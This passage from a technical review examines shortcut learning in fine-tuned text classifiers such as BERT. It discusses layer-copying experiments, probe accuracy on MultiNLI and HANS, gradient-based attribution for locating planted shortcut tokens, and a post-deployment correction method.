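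The layers where a model reads a shortcut may not be the ones whose weights control how much it relies on the shortcut. Khan and colleagues copied layers 0 to 13 from the model trained with changed names into the ordinary fine-tuned one, which produced 66% of the full reduction in name-following on two sets of options. Copying layers 14 to 27 produced 65%, and copying only the parts after the encoder had no effect. Blocking attention to the names in the early layers had made almost no difference, so those layers probably affect how the model represents names and descriptions before the markers read them. In a second pair of models, the shares were 21% and 45%, so any precise division between the layers is doubtful.

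The researchers wrote down predictions about the mechanism beforehand, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong, including one that the model would read the names in its first layers.

### When inference shortcuts appear

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) studied word overlap and the two related rules that HANS tests. They fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT on different amounts of MultiNLI data and trained linear probes to predict the right label from its internal vectors. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 23.

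| Fine-tuning examples | Probe on MultiNLI (%) | Probe on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 61 |
| 100 | 58 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 73 | 58 |
| 16,000 | 86 | 72 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux treat a higher score on MultiNLI than on HANS as a sign of the shortcut. By this measure, the shortcut was absent from the pretrained model and emerged once fine-tuning used more than 1,000 examples. The gap between the two scores was largest in the last five layers. It disappeared when half of the 16,000 fine-tuning examples came from HANS.

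However, the HANS probe's accuracy shows how much useful information the layer contains, not whether the classifier follows the overlap rule. Each dataset appears to have had its own probe, so the HANS probe learned from examples where the rule fails. The pretrained model's low scores on both datasets also make it hard to establish that any information was absent, although DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, gave a similar pattern, with 68% and 70%. The sharp fall on HANS at 8,000 examples is unexplained, and it was smaller in layer 24.

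The better-supported finding is that BERT encoded information it did not use. After BERT was fine-tuned on 16,000 MultiNLI examples, a probe classified 72% of the HANS examples correctly, while BERT's own classifier scored close to chance. This fits McCoy and colleagues' preferred explanation for BERT's failures on HANS.

These shortcuts require comparing two sentences, so they may appear in later layers than shortcuts based on a single word. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) found that no single part of an image classifier accounted for the harm from shortcuts. Early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mainly lost genuine features. It is unknown whether the same division holds for text.

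### Finding shortcut words with input gradients

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can look for it with attribution methods, which rank input words by their influence on the model's prediction. But these rankings are hard to check when nobody knows which words the model used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* avoids this problem by adding examples with special tokens that determine the label, making each dataset 20% larger. On new examples containing these tokens, models trained without the added examples scored 50%, while models trained with them were almost always right. The latter must therefore have used the special tokens, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens first.

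For BERT, the best method was Gradient L2, which computes the derivative of the model's output $f$ with respect to each token's input vector $x_i$ and takes its length, $\lVert\partial f/\partial x_i\rVert_2$. In seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, at least 99% of its top-ranked tokens were the planted ones. The lowest figure was 87%, for long film reviews in which a token counted only if another was present. Averaging the derivative's entries instead of taking its length gave 34% to 46%, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. On an LSTM, Gradient L2 found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests.

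Integrated gradients, which Du, Manjunatha and colleagues used to study BERT's reliance on words with high LMI, did less well. Its precision for single planted tokens in BERT ranged from 16% to 99%, depending on the dataset and on settings such as the choice of empty input. This adds to the uncertainty about how often BERT's most influential word was really a shortcut.

The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and always indicated the correct label, whereas a natural shortcut has counterexamples and competes with words that are genuine evidence for the label. Gradient L2 also doesn't show which label a word favours or whether the word is genuine evidence. Even if it correctly ranked "excellent" above "Spielberg" in one review and below it in another, a person would still have to decide which word was the shortcut.

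*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) presents Shortcut Guardrail, a method for correcting a classifier after deployment without its training data or advance knowledge of the shortcut. The method uses gradient-based attribution to find the most influential tokens, then trains a small LoRA module to keep the model's representation of a text consistent whether or not an individual token is visible. The paper reports better performance under distribution shift in sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and NLI. The method should work best where genuine evidence is spread over several words, because hiding one of them then changes little. In a short review whose only evidence is "excellent", the training could weaken the model's reliance on a word it needs.

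Gradient L2 measures only how strongly the finished model responds to changes in each token, so its success at finding shortcut words doesn't show that those words had large parameter gradients during training. In the classifier that adds up word vectors, it would give "Spielberg", "excellent" and "the" the same value, because the derivative of the score with respect to every word's vector is the head $v$. It works on BERT because BERT is nonlinear and can respond more strongly to changes in some tokens than in others.

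### What the locations imply for the four views

"Spielberg" moves towards words of praise, as it should under ordinary gradient descent. In the simple neural classifier, where the head and the word vectors strengthen each other, updates move every word that predicts "positive" in the same direction, whether the word is a genuine sign of sentiment or a shortcut. The new neighbours therefore fit the view that shortcuts get larger gradients, but they would also appear if the shortcut's gradients were consistent but smaller than those of the task.

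The penalty on weight changes greatly reduced reliance on "book" and "movie" with little loss on the biased test, even though it doesn't target the weaker singular directions of $\Delta W$, where Sun and Troitskii claim shortcuts sit. The penalty equals the sum of the squared singular values of all the weight changes, so it restrains strong and weak directions alike. This result strengthens the suspicion that truncation helps partly by moving the model back towards its pretrained state. It doesn't show where in $\Delta W$ the two words were stored, because nobody decomposed these updates.

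The fine-tuned encoder still contains most of the features other than the shortcut, since a retrained head recovers much of the accuracy and a probe does well on HANS. This suggests that shortcuts don't severely hold back other features in the encoder. Pretraining may have supplied those features before the shortcut could interfere, in which case the shortcut limits how much the head learns to use them. That would be a milder problem than in networks trained from scratch, and more data without the shortcut could repair it.

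The frozen-encoder result supports the view that pretraining is decisive, because the head learned to use "book" and "movie" without any change to their vectors. Chew and colleagues also found that, with the same remedy, models with better pretraining lost less accuracy on the robust test. But the loss was more than three times as large when fine-tuning could change the encoder as when the encoder was frozen, so fine-tuning did more than reweight fixed features. Pretraining seems to make the shortcut available, and updates to the encoder seem to account for much of its strength, at least for these two common words with no counterexamples in the training data.
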